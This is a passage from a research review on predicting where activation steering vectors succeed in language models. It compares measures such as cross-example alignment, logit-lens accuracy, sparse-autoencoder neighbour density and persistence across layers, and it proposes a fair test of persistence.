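Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that many apparent failures come from using one layer and one strength for every concept. To find promising layers, they record activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. For each layer, they compute

alignment = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all pairs of differences

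With 500 differences per concept, alignment is roughly the square of directional agreement if the differences are equally long. An alignment score of 0.25 then corresponds to a directional agreement of about 0.5.

The experiments covered 20 concepts in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. An automatic search tried combinations of layer and steering strength, and a language model scored the resulting text. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score hardly changed on average, but the restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points out of 100.

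These figures come from comparing the restricted search with a search of all layers. A smaller search space can reduce the number of trials by itself, so comparing the restricted search with a search of 15 middle layers would be a stricter test of alignment.

Robertson and colleagues also measured whether a concept's direction changes from question to question. Their measure, granularity, is the average cosine between differences from the same question divided by the average over all pairs. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the granularity is 3, so the direction is fairly consistent within each question but varies between questions. Higher granularity correlated with a lower best score (−0.46) and a longer search (0.44). This fits Braun's explanation that a single vector can be a poor compromise between prompts.

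*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses the logit lens (the unembedding applied directly to a middle layer's activation) instead of agreement between examples. For each layer, it computes

A = share of prompts where the logit lens ranks the correct token first

In 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the highest A at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, across five models.

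Some of this correlation comes from concepts for which both A and the steering effect were close to zero. Among concepts with A above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 to 0.52 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it was 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. An earlier comparison across more varied tasks found no significant correlation (0.18), and the 24 sets were then built with a consistent format. The measure may therefore be much less useful for comparing different kinds of behaviour.

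In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer chosen by A achieved at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect on four of five tasks, but only 0.1% on geography questions. All five tasks have single-token answers, so they may favour late layers more than tasks such as changing a persona would.

In the same paper, a trained probe recognized the target concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. The vector may not have persisted into later layers, or it may have persisted without any later component reading it.

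The paper also measured how much the token scores changed when small random vectors were added at each layer. Steering tended to work worse at layers where these vectors had larger effects, with a rank correlation of −0.71 over five tasks and 26 layers. If steering worked mainly because later layers amplify added vectors in general, the correlation should be positive. But depth may explain the result, since steering became more effective toward the end of the network while sensitivity to random vectors fell. On arithmetic, for example, sensitivity fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24. The test also doesn't measure how much the network amplifies the steering vector itself.

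### Crowded directions in sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also steer with the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, known as features. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether features with many similar neighbours are easier to steer with. They define

neighbour density = average cosine with the 50 most similar features

This depends only on the autoencoder's weights, so they could compute it without running the language model. They then found the lowest strength at which each feature raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. A negative correlation means features in crowded regions needed less strength. The correlations in this table exclude features that never reached the threshold.

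| Model and layer | Depth in the network | Rank correlation | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | −0.29 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | −0.51 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | −0.13, not significant | not reported |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | −0.55 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | −0.33 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | −0.19 | 0% |
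| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | −0.22 | 0% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that density predicts best at shallow to middle depths and fails near the output. Their evidence is mixed. They tested no layer in the first 47% of any network, and in Gemma-2-2B the correlation was strongest at 85% depth. In Qwen3-8B, density did not correlate with the required strength among the features that reached the threshold.

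The steering strength may also have caused the failure at layer 24. Activations there were about 2.5 times as long as at layer 22, and Khan and colleagues say the same strength settings therefore pushed 2.5 times as hard, which made the text incoherent. But if the push grew only in proportion to the activations, its relative size didn't change, and something else must have made layer 24 more fragile.

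The study attributes the successful predictions to overlap between features. Adding one feature's direction also moves the activation along similar directions, which helps if those neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of features that were easy to steer with had an average cosine of 0.129 with the mean direction of the selected features, compared with 0.038 for features that were hard to steer with. Density may therefore matter only because the study selected features more active on safety-related prompts and tested only refusal. A dense region of features about cooking would not help produce refusal in this way.

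### Consistency within a layer and survival across layers

Directional agreement, d′, SNR and alignment all measure whether examples at one layer share a direction or form distinct groups. Their success at predicting steering supports the view that the concept is encoded linearly, because steering works better where one direction describes many examples. It doesn't support a spectral theory in particular, because none of these measures uses the eigenvectors or singular vectors of later layers.

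Later layers could also matter, since a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 corresponds to 48% to 67% of the variation in steerability, and the shared effect of vector length may account for some of that. Agreement within a layer also can't easily explain why Azizi and colleagues could make failing refusal vectors work by removing sharp components, since this barely changed the vectors' directions.

Some evidence links a loss of persistence to failed steering. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually removing noise. The researchers used probes to read the model's internal estimate of time in this process, then tried to change that estimate by steering. Steering at early layers failed. When they added a vector at layer 6, later layers corrected most of the change in the probes' readings, and by the final blocks the readings were nearly the same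 as without steering. Steering toward an extreme time left a lasting difference. But the probes read only the time estimate, so other changes to the activations may have persisted undetected. The researchers made this measurement to explain a failure they had already seen, and didn't use it to predict new ones.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, come closer to testing persistence as a predictor. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters toward 150 concepts, from emojis to a lawyer persona, and generated 1.4 million responses. A language model labelled each response as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict this label from the first few tokens of the response. Its inputs were comparisons between the steered and unsteered models' activations on those tokens, at layers up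 to 15 after the steered one.

One of these inputs was the persistence of the displacement. For difference-in-means vectors, persistence and the cosine between the steered activation and the vector contributed most to the predictions. On 30 concepts that weren't in its training data, the classifier had an average F1 score of 0.69 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the vector's length and the steering strength scored 0.52 to 0.64.

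This is evidence that the direction of the displacement is informative, but it may mostly reflect the vector's strength. Very strong vectors persist whatever they represent, and they also make text incoherent. The classifier was best at recognizing this outcome, detecting 87% to 93% of such cases. It often mistook successful steering for steering that was too weak, and the difference between those two is what a theory of persistence most needs to explain. Fan and colleagues also didn't test whether persistence improves prediction beyond directional agreement, and their method needs a short steered run before it can make a prediction.

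### A fair test of persistence

In a fair test, researchers would choose the persistence measure on one set of behaviours and evaluate it on another. For each behaviour, they would compute a difference-in-means vector and rescale it to a fixed share of the average activation length at the steered layer, such as 20%. This would stop short vectors from looking unsteerable and long ones from looking persistent. When comparing layers, they would also need to report the vector's share of the residual stream at the later layer, because that share shrinks as the stream grows.

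They would then measure how well the displacement persists at several later layers, using fixed neutral texts. Measuring only one layer later is probably too soon to distinguish good vectors from bad ones. In the models that Sinii and colleagues studied, displacements one layer later were very similar across tokens, with cosines of at least 0.8 for every steered layer.

Random vectors of the same length are a useful control for comparing layers. But at a single layer they give every behaviour the same baseline, so they can't change how the behaviours rank. Comparing behaviours requires vectors computed from each behaviour's own texts with shuffled labels.

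To measure success, they would steer the model on new prompts and record the average shift, the share of answers that move the wrong way and the quality of the generated text. They would first predict these outcomes from directional agreement and SNR, then test whether adding persistence improves predictions for the held-out behaviours. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses a similar design for side effects, testing whether its full set of predictors improves on simple baselines such as how often and how strongly a feature is active. For persistence, the baselines should include the original length of the difference in means and how often the unsteered model already shows the behaviour.

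The number of behaviours also limits how weak a correlation such a test can detect. With 36 behaviours, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.46 between persistence and success after controlling for agreement. With 150, it would have the same chance of detecting one of about 0.23. Using many prompts per behaviour would reduce measurement noise but couldn't substitute for testing more behaviours.

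If persistence improved the predictions, the researchers would still have to check whether later components use the surviving direction, for example by measuring how a small step along the vector changes the behaviour's log-odds. Persistence might be necessary for steering even if it didn't improve the predictions, because all the vectors, including those that fail to steer, might persist well enough.
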